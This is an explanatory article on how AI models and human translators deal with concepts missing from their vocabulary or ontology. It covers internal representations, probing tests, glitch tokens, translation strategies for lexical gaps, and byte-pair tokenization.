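# How AI systems handle concepts missing from their learned ontology

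## What does it mean for an AI system to lack a concept?

An AI system that learns from data sorts the world into categories it picked up in training. Sometimes an input calls for a category the system does not have. For example, a translation program is given the name of a custom that only one language has a word for, or a chatbot is asked about a theory that appeared after its training data ended. How the system handles such inputs affects anyone who relies on its output. It also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because people can only state a goal in terms of concepts, which the system may lack.

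Researchers often discuss missing concepts in terms of *ontology*, which in philosophy means the study of what exists. In AI research, an ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a system uses to represent the world. A *learned ontology* is one that the system acquired in training rather than from a programmer. An *ontology mismatch* is a difference between two ontologies, usually a person's and a machine's, that leaves some concept in one without a counterpart in the other.

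### From text to representations

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next piece of a text. Before the model receives a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words or single bytes from a fixed list. The list for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 248,320 entries (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *GlitchPatch*). Common words tend to have their own entry, while the tokenizer splits rarer ones into several tokens.

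The model then looks up an *embedding* for each token, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 2-7B, a model Meta released in 2023). The embedding doesn't depend on context, so "bank" starts with the same numbers in a text about rivers as in one about loans. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 2-7B, which add context. In each layer, an *attention* step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward* step transforms the result for each token separately. Nearby words such as "water", "mud" and "fish" shift the numbers for "bank" towards the riverbank meaning (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every token on its list.

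A *representation* is any pattern in this internal activity that stands for something and that the model uses. The most common working hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activity. If **h** is the list of numbers at some layer and **v** is the direction for a concept, the product **v** · **h** measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers at Anthropic found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It was active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only for the bridge itself. A layer can hold many more concept directions than it has numbers, because a space of many dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles and so interfere with one another only slightly.

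### An ontology that nobody wrote

A model learns the directions that help it in training. Beckmann and Queloz argue that whether a model learns to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge depends on whether the distinction improves its predictions. The resulting concepts can differ from those a person would have chosen. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compared an image classifier's guesses with a human hierarchy of categories to see whether its confusions stayed within a family, such as mistaking an apple for another fruit. Most of them crossed families. The classifier had grouped pictures by visual properties such as colour, while the human hierarchy groups them by biology and use.

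An AI system's concepts can also overlap with human ones without anyone designing them to. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its internal activity.

An ontology includes relations between concepts as well as the concepts themselves, which raises the question of whether a model has one stable set of relations. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. It got 80% right with one worked example in the prompt and 89% with 24. They then measured how similar the model's internal representations of the concepts were to one another, and checked whether this pattern changed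 with the prompt. With 24 or more examples, the pattern hardly changed, correlating at 0.97 with the pattern from 120 examples.

An older result points the other way. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared the answers of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, across different kinds of question. Similarities computed from GPT-3's lists of features accounted for 89% of the variation in the corresponding human data, while its direct ratings of pairs accounted for only 32% of the variation in the same data. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and Xu and colleagues measured internal activity rather than answers, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other. But they make it unsafe to assume that every kind of question draws on the same ontology. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes the more general point that an agent need not have exactly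 one ontology, any more than a person does.

### Five cases

People say that a model "doesn't have" a concept in at least five different situations.

**The word is not a single token.** A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2-7B usually reassembles such words in its early layers. They inserted the internal activity at a word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. This recovered the whole word from at least one layer for 77% of the words they tried. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) show that the position of the split can affect the same model's output. When "advanced" was split as "ad" and "vanced", the model produced sensible continuations such as "technology". When it was split as "advance" and "d", the model produced "raft"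 and "iet", as though the "d" began a new word, even though it has the concept in both cases.

**The token exists but was hardly trained.** *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes *glitch tokens* to tokens occurring too rarely in the training text for their embeddings to be trained properly. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model that reads "fort awesome" correctly describes a library of icons. Without the space, "fortawesome" is a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. The model has learned information about the library, but the glitch token doesn't retrieve it. Current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, still have this problem.

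**A model can be familiar with a word but have limited knowledge of its meaning.** *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 word meanings. Both models came close to people on aspects of meaning such as emotional content, but did worse on what things are like to the senses and how people physically interact with them. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, did better than GPT-3.5, which is consistent with the gap coming from the training data. A reader could not detect this gap from a fluent sentence containing the word.

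**The model represents the concept but people have no word for it.** In one chess position, most strong players would press the attack on the black king by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps the advantage. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) found directions in the program's activity that correspond to such ideas. The researchers could not label the ideas without oversimplifying them, so they taught them to four grandmasters by example. The grandmasters then found AlphaZero's moves more often. Language models provide smaller examples. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained an embedding for a new word that made Google's model Gemma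 answer in one sentence. When asked for synonyms of the word, Gemma listed "lack", which affects the model in a way no English speaker would guess.

**A model has a *conceptual gap*, in the strict sense, when it neither represents a concept nor can build it.** In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) illustrates this with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. The table cannot give the answer to 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and has a procedure for combining them can work it out. A system therefore has a conceptual gap only if it lacks the parts or the procedure, not merely because it lacks a stored entry. In an experiment that Yetman describes, a language model saw sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one region of the spectrum and then had to name colours from another. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time,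 against 13% by chance. The experimenters then rearranged the pairs so that every code had a wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same, and the model scored 36%. A memorised list could not have produced that score, so the model must have built the unfamiliar scheme from relations it already represented.

### Tests for having a concept

The oldest test is behavioural and checks whether the system correctly sorts cases it has not seen. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, passed a demanding version of this test. Its makers withheld a quarter of the tree of possible games from training, and 99.98% of its moves were still legal.

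Another test looks inside. Researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and tries to predict a label, such as whether a word is a noun. A probe can cheat by memorising which words carry which labels. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, guard against this with a control that earlier researchers devised. They give every word a random but fixed label, train a second probe on those, and subtract:

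selectivity = score on the real labels − score on the random labels

A probe that has only memorised words does equally well on both and ends up near zero.

Researchers can also change the activity that is thought to carry a concept and see whether behaviour changes to match. When Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge direction to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports a subtler effect. Changing a single internal feature during translation could, for example, turn the present tense into the past, mostly without disturbing the rest of the grammar.

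Finally, a system that has a concept should be able to reason with it, which means defining it, producing examples and repairing faulty ones, all consistently.

### How the tests disagree

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were right 94% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they got 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They also got about 27% of yes-or-no classifications wrong, compared with the 50% error rate expected from guessing. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

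Those models are now old and the rates have probably fallen, but the reasoning behind the experiment holds up better. An exam can test a person with a few questions because human misunderstandings are few and regular. If *f*\* is the correct way of sorting all possible examples, a good set of exam questions is one where any *person* who agrees with *f*\* on those questions also agrees with it on every other example. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, its correct answers to the same questions don't guarantee that it agrees with *f*\* elsewhere.

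A probe can also rely on different features from those that drive the model's behaviour. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B fed a probe for toxic language and which fed the model's choice of next token. Removing the features that fed only the probe cut its score from 103 to 41 and changed none of the next tokens. Removing those that fed only the output changed every next token and left the probe's score at 102. This separation is partly a product of the design, which sets aside the features they share. Removing the shared features lowered the probe's score by 66 and changed 38% of the tokens. A single next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, since a representation of toxicity might affect the text only several sentences later.

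*Language Unalignability* (2026) measures the disagreement by taking how well a probe can read a structure and subtracting how much an intervention on it changes the model's performance, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the probe reads the structure well but intervening on it barely changes performance. The paper suggests that culturally specific concepts will often score high, but only one case study supports this hypothesis so far.

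Yetman's test for a concept requires an internal state to carry information about a feature, support robust behaviour related to that feature, and play a causal part in producing that behaviour. A pattern that can be read from the system's internal state is therefore not enough to establish a concept. The behaviour doesn't have to be successful, though. Someone who holds a good map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map, and a system that gives a wrong answer may likewise still have the concept.

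Another problem is that researchers choose the labels. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts people and machines seem to share will differ on close inspection. A probe for "sentiment" may have found something that overlaps with sentiment but differs from it in ways nobody has looked for.

### Why the cases must stay apart

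Each of the five cases has its own remedy. Tang and colleagues repaired 85% of the glitch tokens in ten models by feeding in the same text as a different sequence of tokens, without changing the weights. That would not help a model whose training text contained little about how velvet feels, which needs more data instead. When AlphaZero has an idea that chess players lack, the players have to learn it.

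How well a model handles a word also doesn't show whether it has the concept. In tests of the repaired tokens, the model could repeat the string, spell it and count its characters, but a model can do all of that with a nonsense word. Conversely, the model that went wrong on "fortawesome" had the concept all along, and AlphaZero has concepts without any words.

A conceptual gap is the hardest of the five to establish, because it is a claim that something is absent. A failed probe may mean the concept is present in a form that a simple classifier cannot read, a limitation that Schut and colleagues acknowledge for their method. A wrong answer may come from a bad split, an untrained token or a good representation that the model uses badly. A researcher can say that the model lacks the concept only after ruling out these explanations, and even then someone may find a prompt from which the model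 can build it.

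## What do translators do when a language has no word for something?

Human translators also encounter words that have no equivalent in their own language, and their solutions are easier to examine than a neural network's. Anyone who reads both languages can compare a translation with its original to see what the translator kept and lost, and whether someone reading only the translation could tell that anything was missing.

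A *lexical gap* is a concept for which a language has no single word, though its speakers may be able to describe it. For example, English speakers say "the day after tomorrow", while Polish has the single word *pojutrze*. Such gaps are very common. *Translation-based Lexicalization Generation and Lexical Gap Detection* (Li, Hauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of 198 family relationships in 699 languages that lists more than 37,000 gaps. Its compilers inferred many of these from known patterns instead of asking speakers.

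People rarely notice the gaps in their own language. In *Lexical gaps*, the linguist Vladimir Ivir (1977) explained that a language serves its speakers well as long as they stay within the world it developed for. The gaps become visible when people compare two languages or arrange related words in a grid. *Lexical Gaps and Strategies Used by Language Teachers and Translators* (Cabanting Decano, 2021) reproduces Ivir's grid of poultry terms, in which English has "gosling" and "duckling" but a blank for a young turkey. Farmers call it a "poult", but most English speakers don't use the word.

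### What speakers have to specify

Translators also have trouble when the target language makes more distinctions than the source. The linguist Roman Jakobson gave the example of "She has brothers" in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959). Some languages have one form for exactly two things and another for more than two. A translator into such a language has to pick one or write something clumsy like "She has either two or more than two brothers".

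"I hired a worker" is harder to translate into Russian. The Russian verb shows whether the hiring was completed, and the noun shows whether the worker was a man or a woman, but the English sentence doesn't include either fact. A translator going back into English has to choose between "hired" and "have hired", and between "a worker" and "the worker", which the Russian sentence doesn't show. If translators pass the sentence back and forth enough times, all of its original content can disappear. A colleague of Jakobson's compared this to changing money repeatedly at a bad rate. Less is lost when the surrounding text is rich, because the translator can find the missing information there.

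Jakobson concluded that languages differ mainly in what they "must convey", and not in what they "may convey". He was writing about grammar, but vocabulary can also force a translator to specify something the original leaves out. Korean has three common words for a brother, and the choice depends on whether he is older or younger and, if he is older, on whether his sibling is a man or a woman. Suppose a translator has to put "My brother called" into Korean with no other information, and the speaker is equally likely to be a man or a woman. Whatever the speaker's sex, the brother is equally likely to be older or younger.

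| Korean word | Meaning | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hyeong* | a man's elder brother | 1/4 | 2 |
| *oppa* | a woman's elder brother | 1/4 | 2 |
| *namdongsaeng* | a man's or woman's younger brother | 1/2 | 1 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A word with probability *p* adds log₂(1/*p*) bits to what "brother" already conveys, so the average is

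H = ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits.

The translator therefore has to supply 1.5 bits that are not in the English. If the translator knows from context that the speaker is a woman, *hyeong* is ruled out and 1 bit remains. If an earlier passage also makes it 90% likely that the brother is the elder, about 0.47 bits remain. With no context, the best policy is to write *namdongsaeng* every time, which is wrong half the time. The Korean sentence is just as fluent when the word is wrong, so the reader can't tell that the translator guessed. The translator could avoid guessing with *namja hyeongje*, "male sibling", but that is an odd way to talk about one's own brother.

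In the other direction, all three words become "brother", and the English reader loses the same 1.5 bits on average. Writing "elder brother" or "younger brother" cuts the average loss to 0.5 bits, because the reader then lacks only the speaker's sex, and only when the brother is the elder. The figures also don't measure associations. Korean women call older male friends and boyfriends *oppa* too, and "brother" has none of that warmth.

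The example also shows a weakness in the *back-translation test*, a popular check that translates a word and then translates it back. The test can catch information that a translator removed, but not information that a translator made up. Li and colleagues use it to detect words that don't match, and it worked on the Spanish *prima*, a female cousin. Google Translate turned "amo a mi prima" into "I love my cousin" and then into "amo a mi primo", where the cousin is male. But the test would miss the wrong guess about the brother. "Brother" becomes *namdongsaeng* and then "brother" again, so the test would find no error even if the man is ten years older than the speaker.

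### Eight ways to fill a gap

Several scholars have listed the methods translators use, and the lists don't agree. Molina and Hurtado Albir (2002), in *Translation Techniques Revisited*, complain of confusion in both the terms and the categories. The classic list, in Vinay and Darbelnet's *A Methodology for Translation* (1958), gives seven procedures in order of difficulty. Some have little to do with missing words, such as turning "It is not difficult to show" into the French for "It is easy to show". Two later lists are more useful here. Ivir, in *Translation of Culture and Culture of Translation*, names seven procedures for things that exist in one culture and not in the other. Mona Baker's textbook for translators, *In Other Words*, collects strategies from published translations. Adding Baker's "more general word" to Ivir's seven procedures gives eight methods.

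One of Baker's examples shows how much translators can differ. A British car museum advertised restaurants for everyone "from the discerning gourmet, to the Cream Tea expert". A cream tea is an afternoon meal of tea and scones with jam and clotted cream, and few other countries have anything like it.

The German translator used a *loan word* and wrote "Cream-Tea" in quotation marks, presumably expecting that a German who visits such museums would know the custom. A loan word keeps the exact reference and some foreign flavour. A reader who doesn't know the word won't understand it, but can see that something is missing. Vinay and Darbelnet recommend borrowing "coroner" in a French story set in England, since the title of any French magistrate would be only a rough match. However, borrowed words can change their meaning. In Japanese, "feminist" usually describes a man who is too soft with women,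 and a reader who recognises the word will not suspect this.

A *calque* translates a foreign expression piece by piece, as when French speakers made "occupational therapy" into *thérapie occupationnelle*. This works well if the meaning of the whole follows from the parts, but otherwise the meaning gets lost. Canadian French has *parler à travers son chapeau*, from the English idiom "to talk through one's hat", which means to talk nonsense. Someone who has never heard the idiom will notice that talking through a hat is strange but can't work out its meaning from the words.

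Translators can also *coin a new word* from material already in their language. Jakobson's examples come from Chukchee, a language of north-eastern Siberia, whose new literary vocabulary included "rotating nail" for a screw, "writing soap" for chalk and "hammering heart" for a watch. Each coinage names a familiar thing and adds a difference. It is obviously new, and it tells the reader roughly what sort of object to imagine. But it leaves out everything else about the object, so the reader has to guess which features of the familiar thing carry over. Chalk, for example, has the shape and feel of soap but doesn't clean.

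A *paraphrase* explains the meaning in other words. An Arabic translator rendered "affidavit" as a written communication supported by an oath. Baker says this strategy is very precise about what she calls propositional meaning, the part that makes a statement true or false. It conveys tone and association poorly, because words acquire these through use and a newly made phrase has no history. "Alfresco" becomes "in the open" in German, which is accurate but less chic, and the reader can't tell that the original was stylish. Paraphrases are also long. Brazilian coffee growers use *arruação* for clearing the rubbish from under the trees and piling it between the rows, so that fallen beans are easier to recover. The English definition that Baker quotes takes 29 words, so a manual that paraphrased the term 40 times would need 1,160 words for it.

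Translators usually solve that problem with an *added explanation*, which lets them define a loan word once and use it freely afterwards. This preserves more of the meaning than any other strategy, but it interrupts the text. Whether readers notice the addition depends on where the translator puts it. A footnote is obviously the translator's work. The French translator of the first Harry Potter book instead had Harry ask what a *préfet* was and his friend Ron explain, so French readers have no reason to doubt that J. K. Rowling wrote those lines.

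The remaining strategies are harder for a reader to detect. One of the most common is to use a *more general word*. In the instructions for a hair conditioner, "shampoo the hair" became "wash the hair" in both Spanish and Arabic. The translation is still true but less specific, since shampooing is a kind of washing. Because "wash the hair" is an ordinary phrase, nothing suggests that the original was narrower. The loss did no harm here because the same sentence went on to name the shampoo.

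A *cultural substitute* replaces the foreign thing with a local one that should have a similar effect. The Italian translator of the museum's advertisement wrote "expert in pastry", which keeps the tone but changes the reference, since pastry is a food and a cream tea is a meal. The Greek translator of Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* went much further. In Hawking's opening anecdote, an old lady at a scientist's lecture tells him that the world rests on a tower of turtles. In the Greek version, Alice in Wonderland gives the lecture and the Queen tells her that the world is a playing card resting on other playing cards.

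A substitute can leave the reader with a false belief, which is worse than a vague one. Vinay and Darbelnet describe an interpreter who changed an English speaker's remark about cricket into one about the Tour de France. The French delegate then thanked the speaker for mentioning such a typically French sport, and the interpreter had to change the reply back into one about cricket. The interpreter found out about the misunderstanding only because the delegate replied, which the reader of a leaflet usually doesn't do.

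Finally, a translator can *omit* the word. Its meaning is then lost, and if the omission is done well, readers can't tell that anything is missing. In a carpet maker's press release, a new range was "already creating great interest". The Arabic version leaves out "already", so it loses the hint that the interest came sooner than expected. Baker accepts omission only as a last resort, when the meaning is minor and an explanation would distract readers.

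The more smoothly a translation reads, the harder it may be to see what the translator changed. The general word and the cultural substitute are both forms of *substitution*, which means treating an unfamiliar concept as the nearest familiar one. Both produce sentences that sound confident and natural, so a reader who judges a translation by its fluency would prefer them to a loan word with a footnote.

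Ivir thinks choosing the right procedure for a particular text and audience is harder than listing the procedures. Of the 23 translators who answered Cabanting Decano's questionnaire, 10 said that lexical gaps caused problems in their work. The sample was small and came partly from personal contacts, so it gives only a rough idea of how common these problems are.

### Is anything untranslatable?

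NPTEL's *Basic Concepts and Terminology of Translation Studies*, an Indian university lecture, credits the linguist J. C. Catford with dividing untranslatability into two kinds. Linguistic untranslatability comes from differences between the languages, as with a pun. Cultural untranslatability occurs when the other culture lacks the relevant thing or situation, such as a cream tea. Many scholars doubt that the cultural kind exists, since a translator can always describe the meal.

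The strongest version of this view, as Enos (2022) puts it in *Philosophy and Translatability*, is that every sentence in any natural language has a sentence with the same meaning in every other natural language. Enos counts the logician Gottlob Frege, the linguist Edward Sapir and Jakobson among its supporters, and the philosopher Jerrold Katz defended it at the greatest length. On this view, popular lists of untranslatable words are irrelevant. German has the single word *Schadenfreude* where English needs four words, "pleasure at another's misfortune", but both languages can express the idea.

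Katz and Jakobson, however, made slightly different claims. Jakobson held that people can convey any factual experience in any existing language, and that where vocabulary falls short they can borrow words, translate foreign ones piece by piece, coin new ones, stretch old ones or use a longer description. Most of these methods change the language. The weaker claim, that speakers can extend any language to express a given meaning, is much easier to defend than the stronger claim that the language can already express it. For example, some linguists report that traditional Warlpiri, an Australian language, had no numbers. If so, that is a serious problem for the stronger claim but no problem for the weaker one, because Warlpiri speakers can borrow numerals.

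The most serious counterexamples to the stronger claim involve logical words. Linguists have reported that Nez Perce, a language of the north-western United States, has no way to express "must", and that Pirahã, spoken in the Amazon, has no word for "all". Philosophers in this debate usually require a translation to be true in the same circumstances as the original and to have the same logical consequences. "Many dogs barked" therefore can't translate "all the dogs barked", because it doesn't imply that no dog stayed silent. If Pirahã can't express "all the dogs barked" even with a longer phrase, the sentence can't be translated into Pirahã by the universalists' own standard.

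Enos thinks that such cases seriously undermine Katz's exact formulation, but that the data are often hard to interpret and a slightly weaker principle might survive. It's also hard to decide what counts as one language. If a Warlpiri speaker starts to use English numerals, it's unclear whether Warlpiri has gained numbers or the speaker has begun to mix two languages. Enos concludes that the question is badly posed and proposes asking it about the language system inside an individual speaker's mind instead.

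People can also convey a meaning without translating it. Arabic has no short way to say that a teabag has a tag, so Lipton printed a picture of one on the packets it sold in Arab countries. Enos would call this *communicability*, the ability to convey a meaning by any available means, which is a weaker property than having a sentence for it.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka and others raise a different objection, arguing that some words are tied to a way of life. The Russian *toska*, for instance, is a kind of melancholy longing, and much of what it conveys to Russians comes from how they talk, what they read and which feelings they think worth discussing. A dictionary entry can't give an outsider all of that. Baker's point about paraphrase helps explain why, since a word gains associations through repeated use that its definition lacks. French *tu* is a more everyday example. A translator can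 explain that it marks closeness or lower rank, but can't insert the explanation every time a character in a novel says *tu*.

Jakobson considered poetry untranslatable by definition, because the sounds and grammar of the original are part of its meaning. A Russian child reading German tales in translation was astonished to find Death pictured as an old man, because the word for death is feminine in Russian and masculine in German.

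Wierzbicka also thinks words like *toska* can be described. In much of her work, she defines them using a few dozen simple words, such as "I", "want" and "good", that she believes every language has. So both sides expect a long enough description to convey what a word means, but they differ over how much is still missing afterwards. The answer depends on the purpose of the text. A description could leave out most of what matters in a love letter, but may leave out very little that matters in a contract or a scientific report.

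### A missing word and a missing concept

Baker distinguishes two situations that popular lists of untranslatable words mix together. Sometimes people know a concept but have no word for it. Many languages have no equivalent of "landslide" in the electoral sense, but their speakers understand the idea of an overwhelming majority. In other cases the concept itself is new to them, as with the English "airing cupboard", a warm cupboard for drying and storing linen. A translator can paraphrase a familiar concept just by reminding readers of it, but has to explain a new one.

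The first situation is far more common than it looks. In Li and colleagues' database, only Esperanto, Ido and Volapük, all invented languages, have a single word for "aunt or uncle". Speakers of English and many other languages lack the word but easily understand the idea of a parent's sibling.

Even when the concept is new, a description is often enough. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that nobody could understand the word "cheese" without some acquaintance with cheese itself. Jakobson replied that people from a culture without cheese will understand the word once they learn that it means food made of pressed curds. Nobody has tasted ambrosia or nectar, the food and drink of the Greek gods, yet readers of Greek myths use both words correctly.

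But Jakobson attached a condition, which is that these people must already know what curds are, at least from a description. If they don't, someone has to explain curds in terms of milk, and so on until the explanation reaches something they do know. This is the difference between a lexical gap and a conceptual gap in the strict sense, where a person or system neither has the concept nor can build it. The airing cupboard is a lexical gap in most languages and a conceptual gap in hardly any, because nearly everyone has the ideas of warmth, cupboards and linen. (Ivir used "conceptual gap" differently, for a universal concept that happens to have no word in some language. By the definition used here, that is a lexical gap.)

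Some mismatches can be easy to miss because both languages appear to have a word for the same thing. Dictionaries translate the Russian *syr* as "cheese", but in standard Russian it doesn't include cottage cheese, and Jakobson notes that Russians will ask for "cheese and cottage cheese" as separate things. A translator who relies on the dictionary sees no reason to use any of the eight strategies.

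All of those strategies depend on someone noticing the mismatch, which normally takes a person who knows both languages. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson asked how translation could begin without such a person. Matching human concepts to a neural network's internal activity is closer to that situation, because nobody starts out understanding both.

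## What happens to a word that is not in a model's vocabulary?

Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s had a fixed vocabulary, with one embedding per word. Any word missing from it was an *out-of-vocabulary word*, and the systems often could not distinguish such words from one another. Vocabularies were usually limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words because each extra entry made the model larger and slower. By contrast, the German training text used in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) contained about 1.75 million different words.

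### One symbol for every unknown word

*Pointing the Unknown Words* (2016) describes the usual practice at the time, which was to keep the most common words in the vocabulary and replace all others with a single "unknown" symbol. Suppose "sommelier", "Riesling", "oncologist" and "biopsy" are all missing from the vocabulary. Then "The sommelier recommended the Riesling" and "The oncologist recommended the biopsy" both become "The *unknown* recommended the *unknown*", and the model cannot tell them apart. The model could also output the symbol in place of a word in a translation.

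Researchers dealt with unknown words by copying from the source text. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) trained a system to record which source word each unknown symbol in its output came from. A second step then looked that word up in a dictionary, or copied it unchanged if the dictionary didn't have it. In one example, "ecotax" became the French *écotaxe*, and the place name Pont-de-Buis was copied unchanged. *Pointing the Unknown Words* had the model itself decide at each step whether to produce a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source.

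A translation model can copy an unknown word into its output unchanged, much as a human translator uses a loan word. This works well for names, but badly when the two languages use different alphabets or when the word needs a new ending. Copying also gives the model no information about what the word means, so it has to translate the rest of the sentence without that information.

### Byte-pair encoding

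Sennrich and colleagues started from the observation that a competent translator can handle many new words by translating their parts. They looked at 100 rare words in their German text and found 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords and 5 words with a transparent ending, like "sweetish". Their solution was to give the model a vocabulary of word pieces, which they chose with *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), a data compression method from 1994. It works as follows:

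1. Split every word in a training text into single characters. These are the first entries in the vocabulary.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs inside words.
3. Join the commonest pair into one new symbol everywhere it occurs, and add that symbol to the vocabulary.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of merges.

For example, a tiny training text might contain "scroll" 4 times, "roll" 3 times, "doom" 5 times, "king" 3 times and "wing" 3 times. The vocabulary starts with the 12 different letters in these words. The pair "r" + "o" occurs in "scroll" and "roll", so its count is 4 + 3 = 7. Two other pairs also occur 7 times, and ties go to the pair that comes first in the text.

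| Merge | Pair | Count | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + o | 7 | ro |
| 2 | ro + l | 7 | rol |
| 3 | rol + l | 7 | roll |
| 4 | i + n | 6 | in |
| 5 | in + g | 6 | ing |
| 6 | d + o | 5 | do |
| 7 | do + o | 5 | doo |
| 8 | doo + m | 5 | doom |
| 9 | s + c | 4 | sc |
| 10 | sc + roll | 4 | scroll |

After ten merges the vocabulary has 22 entries. To read a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Doomscrolling", the habit of reading bad news on a phone for hours, isn't in the training text:

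- letters: d · o · o · m · s · c · r · o · l · l · i · n · g
- after merges 1 to 3: d · o · o · m · s · c · roll · i · n · g
- after merges 4 and 5: d · o · o · m · s · c · roll · ing
- after merges 6 to 8: doom · s · c · roll · ing
- after merges 9 and 10: doom · scroll · ing

A person would choose this split too, but BPE produces it only because of the counts. It joins letters that often occur together, regardless of meaning. If training had stopped at eight merges, "s" and "c" would have remained separate tokens. The same ten merges split "kingdom" into k · ing · do · m, where "ing" is not a verb ending and "do" is not a verb.

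### When the pieces help and when they mislead

Sennrich and colleagues scored each system on individual words, combining the share of its words that were correct with the share of the correct words it produced. A perfect score is 100. "Rare" words are outside the 50,000 most common in the training text, and "unseen" words don't occur in it at all.

| Method | German, rare | German, unseen | Russian, rare | Russian, unseen |
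|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown symbol | 20.4 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| Dictionary or copying | 36.8 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 6.6 |
| BPE | 41.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 | 18.3 |

Splitting words into pieces beat the older methods everywhere except on unseen German words. Many of those are names, which an English-to-German system can copy unchanged. A Russian translation has to spell the name in another alphabet, and in Russian BPE did nearly three times as well as copying.

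Splitting words into pieces helped most clearly with compounds. For "health research institutes", the dictionary system produced *Forschungsinstitute* ("research institutes"), omitting "health". A BPE system built the correct *Gesundheitsforschungsinstitute* from the pieces Gesundheits · forsch · ungsin · stitute. A linguist would not divide the word this way, so the model can use pieces well even when they are not meaningful units.

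When a word's meaning doesn't follow from its parts, splitting it into subwords can be worse than leaving it untranslated. "Asinine situation" should have been translated into German as *dumme Situation*. The dictionary system left "asinine" in English, so a reader could see the error. A BPE system produced *Asinin-Situation*, which looks like a German word but isn't one. Names can go wrong in a similar way. One system turned *rakfisk*, a Norwegian fermented fish, into something like "prafisk" in Russian, because it had learned a false match between "rak" and "pra" from other words that the tokenizer had split differently in the two languages.

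A model can handle a rare word better when the word has no vocabulary entry of its own. One system had whole-word entries for the 500,000 most common German words and spelled the rest with pairs of letters. Its accuracy fell as words got rarer, down to words that occurred only twice in training, then recovered for the words spelled with letter pairs. The model had seen each letter pair many times but had hardly seen the rarest words with their own entries.

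### From characters to bytes

The toy tokenizer still can't encode "doomed", because none of its training words contains an "e". A real tokenizer has the same problem with an emoji or a rare Chinese character. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, avoided it by starting from bytes instead of characters. Computers store all text as bytes, and there are only 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that includes them all can represent any text. An English letter takes one byte, while an Amharic letter takes three.

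Most large models still use this method. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for its open models, describes a byte-pair vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The tokenizer uses longer entries where it can, and single bytes for characters without an entry.

How often this happens depends on the language. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran public text in 33 languages through the tokenizers of three recent Chinese models and counted the fallback bytes as a percentage of all tokens:

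| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| Korean | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Hebrew | 0.2 | 12.3 | 43.9 |
| Georgian | 0.6 | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Amharic | 45.1 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

The Hebrew row shows that the cause is the vocabulary, not the language. Qwen3.8 has the largest of the three vocabularies and enough Hebrew entries that it needs almost no byte tokens for Hebrew. Its average Amharic token still covers only 1.9 bytes, less than one letter.

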